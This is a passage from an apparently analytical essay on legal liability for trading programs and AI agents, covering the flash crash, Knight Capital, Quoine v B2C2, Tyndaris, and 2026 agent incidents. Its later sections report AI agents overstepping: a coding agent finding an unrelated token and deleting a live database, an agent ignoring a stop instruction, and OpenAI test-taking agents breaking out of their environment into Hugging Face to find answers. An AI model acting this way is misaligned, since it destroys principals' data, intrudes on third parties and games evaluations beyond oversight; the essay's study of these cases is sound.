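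Nobody seems to have been held responsible for it. The official report did not name the seller, which the press soon identified as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The regulators said they were satisfied that the firm was only hedging, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, and there is no sign that either regulator penalised it. Selling a lot of futures quickly is legal. The firm may have lost money by selling so fast, since Menkveld and Yueshen find that such a crash can be extremely costly for a large seller, but that would not have compensated anyone else who sold at the bottom.

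It is less clear whether anyone at the firm was to blame. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* points out that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. That is a good excuse for failing to foresee that a trillion dollars would briefly vanish, but a weaker one for giving a program $4.1 billion of futures to sell on a volatile day with no instruction to pause if the price collapsed. Pausing would have left the firm's shares unprotected while the program waited, but it was easy to foresee that a huge sale at any price might push the price down. I think whoever chose the settings deserves some blame for omitting the instruction, but not for everything that followed.

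### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this system lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

The system still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and never tested whether the old function still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. The new code should have gone onto eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked.

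When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders switched on the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function couldn't register that an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Knight made 4 million trades in 397 million shares in response to 212 customer orders. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on the old function there too.

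Knight's case is closer to a malfunction than to a misread goal. The old function was written to keep trading until a counter reached its target, and the counter no longer moved. Trading on that basis could be called a bad objective, but nobody had chosen it. If Knight's system had worked as its designers intended, it would have filled 212 orders and stopped. The program in the flash crash did work as intended, and someone would have had to change the instruction itself to prevent the harm.

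It is also easy to find fault at Knight. Before trading began, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data, and had fixed only that particular problem.

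Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had already lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010.

### Duties that don't depend on what the program was for

The SEC's market access rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers and dealers that can trade directly on a stock exchange to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks. The controls must block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, that are clearly mistaken in price or size, or that look like duplicates. The firm must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

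A regulator enforcing this rule has to decide only whether the firm had adequate controls, not what a program was meant to do or whether anyone could have predicted its behaviour. Knight had been breaking the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before its losses. A breach of the rule is like a control gap in this respect, because an inspector can find it before anyone is hurt. But the rule doesn't impose strict liability, since a firm with reasonable controls doesn't break it merely because something gets past them.

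The rule also makes it hard for a broker to pass its duties to someone else. According to SEC guidance reported in the National Law Review, a broker may hand certain controls to a client by contract only if the client is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and isn't trading for its own account.

The chief executive's certificate is a little like the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed, since a senior person accepts responsibility before anything goes wrong. It achieved little at Knight, where the chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" for complying, without noticing that this was different from stating that it complied.

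The European Union's MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, is more explicit about testing and shutdown. Firms must test their trading algorithms, monitor them as they run, set limits on them and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. They must also prevent their systems from contributing to a disorderly market, even with orders that aren't mistaken.

Controls of these kinds would have been much more useful at Knight than in the flash crash:

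| Control | Knight Capital | The flash crash program |
|---|---|---|
| Financial limit | Would have stopped it early | Little use, as the seller had a $75 billion portfolio |
| Block on mistaken or duplicate orders | Would have caught the repeated orders | Little use, as every order was deliberate |
| Testing | Would have exposed the missing counter | Useful only if the test included a panic |
| Shutdown | Useful once staff knew which system to stop | Useful if someone was watching the price |

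### What the rules leave out

The American rule would not have applied to the program in the flash crash anyway, because it covers "trading in securities" and E-minis are futures. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a counterpart for futures, Regulation AT. It would have required firms at several stages of a trade to have their own controls, according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*. The commission dropped it in June 2020 by three votes to two (FIA, *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, 2020).

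In its place, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) put three broad duties on exchanges, which must have rules and controls to prevent disruption and must report serious incidents. This approach has some merit, because an exchange can see everyone's orders, whereas Waddell & Reed could see only its own, and an exchange's safeguard paused trading on the day of the crash. But the principles give the firm that writes a program's instructions less reason to think about those instructions than a direct duty would. The principles remain the approach to futures in 2026, and the market access rule was still listed in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, in July.

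Responsibility is harder to assign when several programs cause a crash together while each stays within its limits. SEC staff (2020) found that algorithmic trading improves markets in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. Rules about each firm's controls don't address this kind of harm very well. The EU requirement that firms avoid contributing to market disorder addresses it better, but a firm can't easily test how its program will interact with other firms' programs because it has never seen their code.

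These rules also do not compensate other traders. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, and 37 of those by more than 10%. The SEC noted that some traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. None of the sanctions paid anything to the traders who lost. Besides the fine, they were a censure, an order not to break the rules again and a review by an independent consultant, according to NYU's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

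Fairly compensating the traders Knight had harmed would have been difficult. Much of the money Knight lost went to other traders, but not to those. Someone who spent $5,000 on a stock that Knight had pushed up by 10% overpaid by about $450, and whoever sold them the shares kept the difference. The buyer would have had to prove how much of the rise Knight caused, and the sum was too small to justify a lawsuit. The loss was also purely financial, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably have failed. A trader with a contract is in a stronger position, and the leading private lawsuits over trading programs have depended largely on contracts.

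## Quoine v B2C2 and Tyndaris v VWM: trading programs in court

On 19 April 2017, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold about 309 ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 3,092 bitcoin. The ether was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine, the Singapore exchange that hosted the trades, reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Singapore's highest court had to decide whether the trades were binding, although no human knew about them until they were over.

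### How the programs came to trade

Quoine ran the exchange and did about 98% of its market-making, which means constantly offering to buy and sell so that other people can trade. Its market-making program took prices from other exchanges. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed some passwords on 13 April and forgot to update this program, which then stopped placing orders to trade between ether and bitcoin. Nobody noticed because the error alerts were off.

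Over the next six days the remaining orders gradually ran out. Two of Quoine's customers had borrowed ether from it to trade with. With so few orders left, Quoine's platform calculated that the customers' collateral no longer covered their loans. It began buying ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's.

B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were no orders, it couldn't calculate a price and would stop. Maxime Boonen, the director who had designed almost all of it, therefore gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He started with a very high number, reduced it to 50 bitcoin and settled on 10. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin, so the two customers paid roughly 250 times the market rate.

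Every program did what its programmers had told it to do. The mismatch between goal and instructions was mainly on Quoine's side. Quoine wanted to protect its loans, but its instruction to buy at the best available price had no upper limit, much as the selling program in the flash crash had no lower limit. The platform also didn't check whether customers could pay. One of them, the trading firm Pulsar, had about 13.5 bitcoin, and the platform spent about 3,000 on its behalf.

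### The programmer's-knowledge test

Contract law usually holds people to bad bargains. It makes an exception for unilateral mistake, where one side is mistaken and the other knows it, as when a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, and the buyer realises this and accepts at once. In Singapore, the contract is void, as if nobody had made it, when the mistake concerns a fundamental term and the buyer actually knew about it. If the buyer didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of law, only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably.

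Quoine argued that its customers thought they were buying at something close to the market price. But the trades happened around midnight, when nobody at B2C2 was watching. If only knowledge at the moment of trading counted, a firm that traded by program could exploit any mistake, however obvious. Quoine suggested asking what the parties would have known if they had met on the floor of an exchange that night. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had reserved no right to review the results.

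The majority looked to the programmer instead. B2C2's program was deterministic, so a court could work backwards from what it did to what Boonen had in mind when he wrote it. Under the majority's test, a court decides whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken person would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. He needn't have foreseen the particular mistake, only the type. Anything that he or whoever ran the program learned later, up to the moment of the contract, also counts, so a firm can't notice an error and leave its program running to profit from it.

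Boonen passed this test. The majority accepted the trial judge's findings that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew the order book might empty, but thought a sale at that price unlikely and had never considered the exchange's forced purchases. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine argued that this showed Boonen recognised a mistake. The majority answered that the email came after the contracts, and that someone who had designed his program to exploit a breakdown would not have reacted that way.

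The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work, but were not mistaken about a term of the contracts. That was enough to defeat the argument that the contracts were void. The court left open whether equity can help with mistakes about circumstances, so it used the programmer's-knowledge test to decide the argument from equity.

Quoine had therefore broken its promise that completed trades were irreversible. A risk statement on its website said it could cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but Quoine had not given users enough notice of this clause for it to be part of the contract. Quoine was liable for cancelling the trades, not for its carelessness with the passwords, so on this reasoning it would have been liable even if the breakdown had been nobody's fault. The court left damages to be decided later.

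### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, agreed that the mistake was not about a term. But he thought the majority had left out the state of the market when the parties made the contract, which usually matters most. On the majority's approach, Quoine had to show either that Boonen foresaw these exact trades, which is impossible, or that he believed nobody could ever accept his price except by mistake. Lord Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't accept whatever happens when they break down.

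He would ask what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known about the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would clearly have recognised a breakdown, as B2C2 did as soon as it looked. He would have made the contracts voidable in equity, so that a court could refuse to undo them if the bitcoin had already passed to an innocent buyer. He didn't treat Quoine's carelessness as decisive, because the same failure could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He also thought it could be unconscionable to keep a windfall after recognising it as an error, even without having caused it.

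The majority's argument that the parties chose to trade this way is strong against Quoine, which could easily have put a price limit in its code or a proper cancellation clause in its contract. It is weaker against the two customers, who didn't write the code that bought the ether. If Quoine had let the trades stand, the customers would have owed thousands of bitcoin they didn't have, and Quoine had disclaimed responsibility for their losses in its terms.

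Lord Mance's approach gives a fairer result here, but less certainty. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's program had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. It is also unclear how far from the market rate a price must be to signal a breakdown. Any trader would recognise one at 250 times the usual rate, but traders might well disagree at twice the usual rate in a market this volatile.

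### If the program learns or plans for itself

The majority used "deterministic" in two senses. In the first, a program always produces the same output from the same input. In the second, it does only what its programmer told it to do, without developing responses of its own. B2C2's program was deterministic in both senses, but a trained neural network can be deterministic only in the first. It may quote the same price whenever it gets the same orders, although its developer had no idea what that price would be. The majority's reasoning depends on the second sense, because otherwise a court can't infer the programmer's purpose from what the program does.

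The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have "a mind of their own". In *AI-powered investments* (2019), the law firm Simmons & Simmons also took his decision to leave room for a different result when a system operates autonomously of its programmers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce defines AI as technology that is autonomous. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the Taskforce's draft statement used "autonomous" to mean that the relationship between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. B2C2's program had almost the opposite characteristics.

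Suppose B2C2 had trained an agent to maximise profit, and the agent learned a tactic that nobody at B2C2 had thought of: when the order book empties, it asks for 10 bitcoin, because forced buyers will pay anything. The majority's test, applied literally, would let B2C2 keep the money, because no programmer knew about the tactic or intended it. If a programmer had written the same tactic by hand, B2C2 would probably lose, so a firm would be better off understanding its agent less.

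A court could avoid this result by focusing on the people who run the agent. Under the majority's test, what they learn before the contract is made already counts. B2C2 would have little excuse if trial runs had shown the agent profiting from breakdowns, or if the agent had done so once and the firm had left it running. But this approach wouldn't help the first victims, like the first workers to fall in the warehouse.

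A court could also look at the agent's objective and the limits placed on it. A reasonable developer would expect an agent that maximises profit to exploit other people's errors unless something stops it, and the majority accepted that foresight of a type of mistake is enough. But the offer must also be one that *only* a mistaken person would ever accept, which is hard to show for a learning agent because it makes many kinds of offer and sensible people accept most of them. The court would have to ask instead whether the firm took reasonable steps to stop the agent exploiting obvious errors. That question would be closer to negligence, and to the duties that regulators impose on trading firms, than to the law of mistake.

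Some agents write out a plan before they act. A plan in the log to trap forced buyers would be good evidence of what the agent was doing, though it may leave out what determined the price. The court would also need a legal basis for treating the plan as the firm's own, since the agent is not a person whose knowledge counts in law.

Lord Mance's test requires none of this evidence. Its result is the same whether the price came from a fallback, a neural network or a plan, which makes it the best of these approaches for contracts at absurd prices. It wouldn't cover an agent that made small gains from many minor errors, and it only undoes the contract, without deciding who was to blame.

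It may also be hard to use in England. The Singapore Court of Appeal noted that English cases suggest, on balance, that courts there have no equitable power to undo a contract for unilateral mistake. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the taskforce's non-binding final statement that a contract whose subject matter is AI "poses no special difficulty". That is easier to accept for a contract to supply an AI system than for a contract that an AI system has made.

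The English Commercial Court has since considered a related question about fraud in *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP and others* (2025). Denmark's tax authority tried to recover about £1.4 billion in dividend tax refunds. Its largely automated system had paid 4,170 claims, according to Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026). To prove fraud, the authority had to show that it had relied on false statements. English law accepts that a computer system can rely on a statement if its designers built it on the basis that the statement would be true. The authority produced no evidence that its system was designed this way, and the system paid whenever someone submitted a completed form. The judge found that the authority's controls were "so flimsy as to be almost non-existent" and dismissed the claim. The Court of Appeal will hear an appeal in March 2027.

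The Danish case wasn't about mistake, so it doesn't test the rule in Quoine directly. But both courts worked back from what a program did to why people had designed it that way, and both ruled against the party whose own system lacked an obvious check. If nobody can explain what a learning agent relies on, this method may let its owner escape liability when the agent exploits someone else's mistake, but may also leave the owner unable to prove fraud when someone deceives the agent.

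### What the seller said about the machine

Tyndaris v VWM involved a system that was meant to learn, but the dispute was mainly about how it was sold. In March 2017 Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, had lunch in Dubai with Raffaele Costa of the investment manager Tyndaris. Costa described a fund that AI would run without human intervention. A computer called K1, developed by the Austrian company 42.cx, would read news and social media, judge investors' mood and predict US stock futures prices. According to Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019), Li eventually let K1 manage $2.5 billion, made up of $250 million of his own cash and the rest borrowed.

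Live trading began in late 2017. On 14 February 2018, K1 predicted that the S&P 500 index would rise and ordered $1.5 billion of futures. The index fell on news of higher inflation and triggered a stop-loss, a preset level (here 1.4%) at which the broker sells to limit the damage. The fund lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours.

Li's company VWM lost about $22 million overall and demanded that Tyndaris stop trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court ruled on whether Tyndaris had misled Li.

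A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to make a contract. VWM therefore had to show that Costa said something untrue about K1 and that Li invested because of it. A court can investigate both with emails and witnesses, even if nobody can explain K1's predictions. VWM didn't have to explain why K1 predicted that the index would rise, or show that a better system would have predicted a fall.

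Li said he was told that K1 would use deep learning to set a suitable stop-loss each day. Costa denied this and said he had told Li that humans would set it. The founder of 42.cx told reporters that K1 was not designed to set stop-losses, only to produce signals, and that Tyndaris decided how to act on those signals. If the founder was right, people rather than K1 chose the level that turned a temporary fall into a permanent loss. If Costa also said what Li remembered, his statement was false, however good K1's predictions were.

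A seller who describes a system accurately is not liable for misrepresentation, even if the system then loses a lot of money, and Tyndaris said it had never guaranteed a profit. The investor would then have to argue that the manager used the system without reasonable care, which brings back the difficult questions about testing and human oversight. People who never dealt with the seller, such as the traders who sold at the bottom of the flash crash, can't claim misrepresentation either. The claim also depends on somebody having made a statement, and in a Bloomberg report republished by Insurance Journal, the product liability lawyer Karishma Paroha asked what happens "when we're not being sold to by a human".

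## PocketOS and the retail trading agents of 2026: who bears the loss by contract

Tyndaris and VWM could argue over what a salesman had promised, but companies that supply AI agents now usually put the risk on the customer in their standard terms. An accident at PocketOS shows who ends up with the loss. The small American company makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's live database in nine seconds.

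### How the database disappeared

The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes before release, when it encountered a login credential that didn't match. It searched for an API token, a key that lets one program command another, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The agent used it to delete the Railway storage volume that held the live database. Railway's system didn't require confirmation. As far as Crane could tell, the backups were gone too, and the newest copy he could restore was three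 months old.

The agent pursued a legitimate goal by a means Crane would never have accepted, much as Heyneman's agent did in Davos.

On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, two or three days after the deletion. The lasting loss was a weekend of disrupted business and emergency work, and Crane's post did not estimate its cost.

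### Where the accounts differ

Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane about the command and the overpowered token. But he disputes Crane's belief that Railway kept its only backups inside the volume they were meant to protect. He explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Abdelwahab also rejects Crane's complaint that every Railway token had full powers. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

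Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). Some social media users also thought PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age, *Gone in 9 seconds*). Both descriptions seem fair, since Crane left a key where the agent could find it but didn't know what the key could do.

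Cooper and Crane agree that the recovery took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. If so, most of the outage came from the delay in getting the right help. Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion.

Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic. The case against Cursor therefore relies on Crane's account, including his claim that Anysphere advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems.

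### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied with a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive, and said it had broken the rule. It added "I violated every principle I was given" and listed its failures. Crane presents this reply as an on-the-record admission.

A person's confession is good evidence partly because people rarely admit to things that will harm them, and partly because they may remember why they acted. The agent had nothing to lose by confessing, and it may not have had any access to the causes of what it did. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. Crane asked the question after a disaster, and the agent could evidently draw on the text of its rules,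 so a contrite list of broken rules was a likely answer whatever had caused the deletion.

The agent also misdescribed the rules in its confession. It quoted a rule against destructive "git" commands, which alter the recorded history of a project's code, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. It also confessed to not reading Railway's documentation, though none of the rules Crane quotes required it to.

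An agent from the coding platform Replit produced a similar confession in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that after wiping a live database during a freeze on changes, the agent told its user, Jason Lemkin, that it had panicked and that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part". People who make terrible mistakes often say they panicked, so we can expect a model trained on human writing to produce the same excuse. The confession is therefore weak evidence that panic caused the deletion.

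The PocketOS confession helps confirm which rules the agent had received, and Crane could check those against the agent's settings. To find the cause, an investigator would do better to read the command log and then rerun the task many times on dummy data. Suppose the agent deleted the volume in 30 of 100 runs, but never did so once a rule mentioned storage. That would be much better evidence that the rule's wording mattered than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

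The confession is even weaker as evidence of guilt. The agent isn't a person who can be guilty, and it is hard to see why its words should count as an admission by Anysphere or Anthropic. If anything, the confession draws attention away from both companies by leading people to blame the agent, which is the only participant that can't pay for the loss.

### Who could have prevented the loss

| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee | What its terms or documents put on others |
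|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How the model tends to behave | That agents sometimes take destructive steps | Its consumer terms make users responsible for the system's actions |
| Anysphere | The agent's instructions and approval steps | The same, from earlier accidents | Customers bear the risk, and a cap limits claims |
| Railway | Token powers, confirmation, undo and disaster backups | That one API command could permanently delete live data | Its documentation warned that such deletions were permanent |
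| PocketOS | Where it kept the token, and whether it had separate backups | That an agent might misuse any access it found | Its contracts with the rental firms decide what it owes them |
| Rental firms | Whether they kept their own list of bookings | Ordinary software failures | Their contracts with drivers decide what they owe them |

Railway could probably have prevented the loss most easily. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions through its API had no such delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. An employee answers that deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Railway extended the delay to the API within days of Crane's post.

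PocketOS was also at fault. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so Crane could have learned of the risk. In his favour, Railway didn't warn him what the token could do when he created it. But a company whose customers can't operate without its data should have kept a recent copy somewhere else.

Anysphere's fault is harder to assess without its side of the story. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of the Cursor team admitted to a critical bug. If Crane knew about such cases before April, they count against PocketOS as well, because the company kept using the agent where it could access a live token.

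### What Anysphere's terms do with the loss

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, customers bear all risks of using the software's "Suggestions", which include code, outputs and "other functions". *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) dates this clause to June 2025, ten months before the accident. Under another clause, anyone who switches on a feature that runs code without review assumes the risk of outages and data loss, and is solely responsible for having safeguards. Whether that second clause would matter in this case depends partly on whether PocketOS had switched the feature on.

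Anysphere also excludes liability for lost profits and caps its other liability at six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. A separately negotiated master agreement replaces these terms, but a small company is less likely to have the bargaining power to get better ones.

Suppose a customer pays $200 a month and loses $50,000 when the agent deletes the customer's data. The customer can recover at most $1,200. Now suppose this happens to 20 customers a year, and Anysphere could prevent every case with an approval step costing $300,000 a year. The step would save customers $1 million a year but save Anysphere at most $24,000 in compensation, so Anysphere would have a financial reason to add it only if it feared losing customers.

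There is a reasonable case for such terms. Anysphere can't know how valuable each customer's data is, and unlimited liability could make a cheap tool very expensive. The customer knows what it stands to lose and can make backups. Publicity may also give vendors some of the incentive to prevent harm that liability would. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, and Railway changed its system within days.

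But customers can't rely on publicity to get their data back. The customer who lost a volume on 13 April asked whether Railway had any infrastructure backup, and the employee described the deletion as permanent. Later, in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, someone told the user docrocket-mad that nothing could be done without the user's own backups. The user then asked Railway to use the disaster backups it had used for PocketOS. These cases may differ technically from PocketOS's, but neither customer could point to a contractual right to the same recovery.

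The terms are hardest to justify for the rental firms, which didn't choose the agent, see the token or know where Railway kept its backups. They could have printed out Saturday's bookings, but that is a lot to expect of firms that pay PocketOS to keep their records. They also never agreed to Anysphere's terms, so its liability cap doesn't bind them. This probably helps them very little, because negligence and product liability law don't usually cover purely financial losses like theirs. Their best claim is against PocketOS, which may be unable to pass the loss on.

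### Lobstar Wilde and the brokers' small print

On 22 February 2026, a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X and sent its entire holdings instead, according to the personal finance site Finder. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". By the bot's own account, which is weak evidence, it gave away about $250,000.

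This looks more like an execution error than the misread instruction Finder describes, since the bot apparently had the right goal but got the amount wrong. The instruction to "make no mistakes" set no limit on the amount. A fixed cap on each transfer would have stopped the payment without anyone having to react in time. The same person built the bot, funded it and set it to work, so that person should clearly bear the loss.

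Those roles are separate when a broker lets customers trade through an AI agent, as several American firms began to do in 2026. Finder compared their published disclosures:

| Service | What the customer accepts | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | All risk of trades the agent makes | Separately funded account, and an alert for each trade |
| Public | Sole responsibility for checking instructions and whether a strategy is suitable | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
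| SoFi (with Composer) | The final decision on every trade | Customer sets rules and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading | Separate account, with limits on capital, assets and trade size |

Webull's terms are similar, but Finder found no separate account in its disclosures, so an agent there connects directly to the customer's main one.

Suppose a customer types "put 500 into Ford" when the shares cost $12, meaning $500, but the agent buys 500 shares for $6,000. If the price falls by 10% before the customer notices, the loss is $600 instead of $50. A $1,000 limit per trade would have blocked the order. Robinhood's alert would arrive after the purchase, and testing a strategy on past prices may not reveal that the agent has misunderstood what its owner wants. The market access rule probably wouldn't help either, because $6,000 is an ordinary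 size for an order.

Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. The comparison would give this customer good evidence of a misreading, but under the terms it wouldn't entitle them to any money. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation wouldn't pay either, because it covers up to $500,000 per customer when a brokerage fails and assets go missing, not losses on unwanted trades.

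Robinhood has a better argument for its terms than a firm that supplies its own agent would. Its customers choose to connect agents that Robinhood didn't build and doesn't control, supervise or audit. A firm that supplies its own agent can test how the agent interprets common instructions, which an individual customer can't easily do.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent misread its instructions or followed them and lost money. Jake Nesler, a software engineer who tested a Claude-based trading agent with simulated money, found that it kept choosing safe shares and had to push it repeatedly towards riskier trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*. If an agent like that makes a bad bet, the owner may well have asked it to take the risk. This is a fair reason for brokers not to insure every loss, but not for excluding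 clear misreadings. Exchanges also have a financial reason to welcome agents, because agents trade often and exchanges make money from trading volume.

### The AI developers' own terms

The companies that build the underlying models protect themselves in much the same way. Anthropic's consumer terms make users responsible for "all Actions" that the system takes on their behalf. In a passage recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, Anthropic also warns that these actions may not "operate as you intended", which is close to a definition of a misread goal. But PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so its main contract was with Cursor's maker, Anysphere.

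Loyal Agents, a project that wants providers to accept duties of loyalty and care, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four make the user bear the risk of relying on the system. Under OpenAI's separate business agreement, neither OpenAI nor the customer is the other's agent. A company that builds a product on one of these models could still promise its own customers more, as Loyal Agents points out, but it would then bear a risk that the model's developer had declined.

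Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest builders of AI agents has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The law firm also cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, a business can't escape liability by claiming that its agent went on a frolic, though Yao's analogy might suggest otherwise. A business could therefore have to compensate the people its agent harms and be unable to recover the money from the developer.

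None of these contracts binds an injured person who didn't agree to it. If a patient receives the wrong dose because a hospital's agent deleted a record, the patient can sue the hospital or the developer for negligence. The contracts may still determine who finally pays. Anysphere's terms, for example, require customers to cover its costs when their misuse of the software leads to a claim, much as Flex-N-Gate's terms would have made Prodomax pay Flex-N-Gate's legal bills.

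### What regulators and Congress have asked for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 report that an agent with a badly designed reward function could make decisions that harm investors. It expects firms to have a framework for supervising such tools, according to Finder. In June, the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable when an agent makes the decision, and whether a broker's obligations still apply when another company's AI places the trade. Finder had not seen a public reply. The second question matters most for customers, because a broker's legal duties may hold even if the contract puts every loss on the customer.

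Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). The fiduciary label alone may not change who bears the loss. Coinbase already offers a separate advice service that is registered as a fiduciary and needs the customer's approval before it acts, yet Finder reports that its terms still make the customer fully responsible for trading. To shift the loss, the law would also have to limit the responsibility a provider can disclaim.

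Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a tougher bill on 1 October 2026. Dickinson Wright reports that their AI Agent Accountability Act could expose the builders of agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability. But the bill targets agents that hack into computer systems, so it might not have helped PocketOS, whose agent used the company's own key.

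## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face: harm that no one intended

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had tasked with scoring well on a difficult test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Unlike PocketOS, Hugging Face had not chosen the agents or given them a task. It said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

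The agents pursued a legitimate goal by means that nobody had approved. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI's training may have encouraged this, because it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The warehouse robots learned to cut close to people in much the same way.

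OpenAI developed and deployed the agents and was their only principal, so it is the one obvious defendant, whereas Holbrook's husband had to work out which of several companies to pursue. If nobody is liable, it will be because OpenAI's conduct doesn't meet the legal conditions for liability.

### Why hacking law is a poor fit

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It also lets a victim sue after losing at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright explains. State hacking laws also generally require intentional or knowing conduct.

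If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to copy the answers, a prosecutor could rely on the employee's intent. But the agents did it, and American law usually treats software as a tool of whoever uses it, like a burglar's crowbar. On this view, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at OpenAI intended the break-in, but nobody there seems to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face or known that they would.

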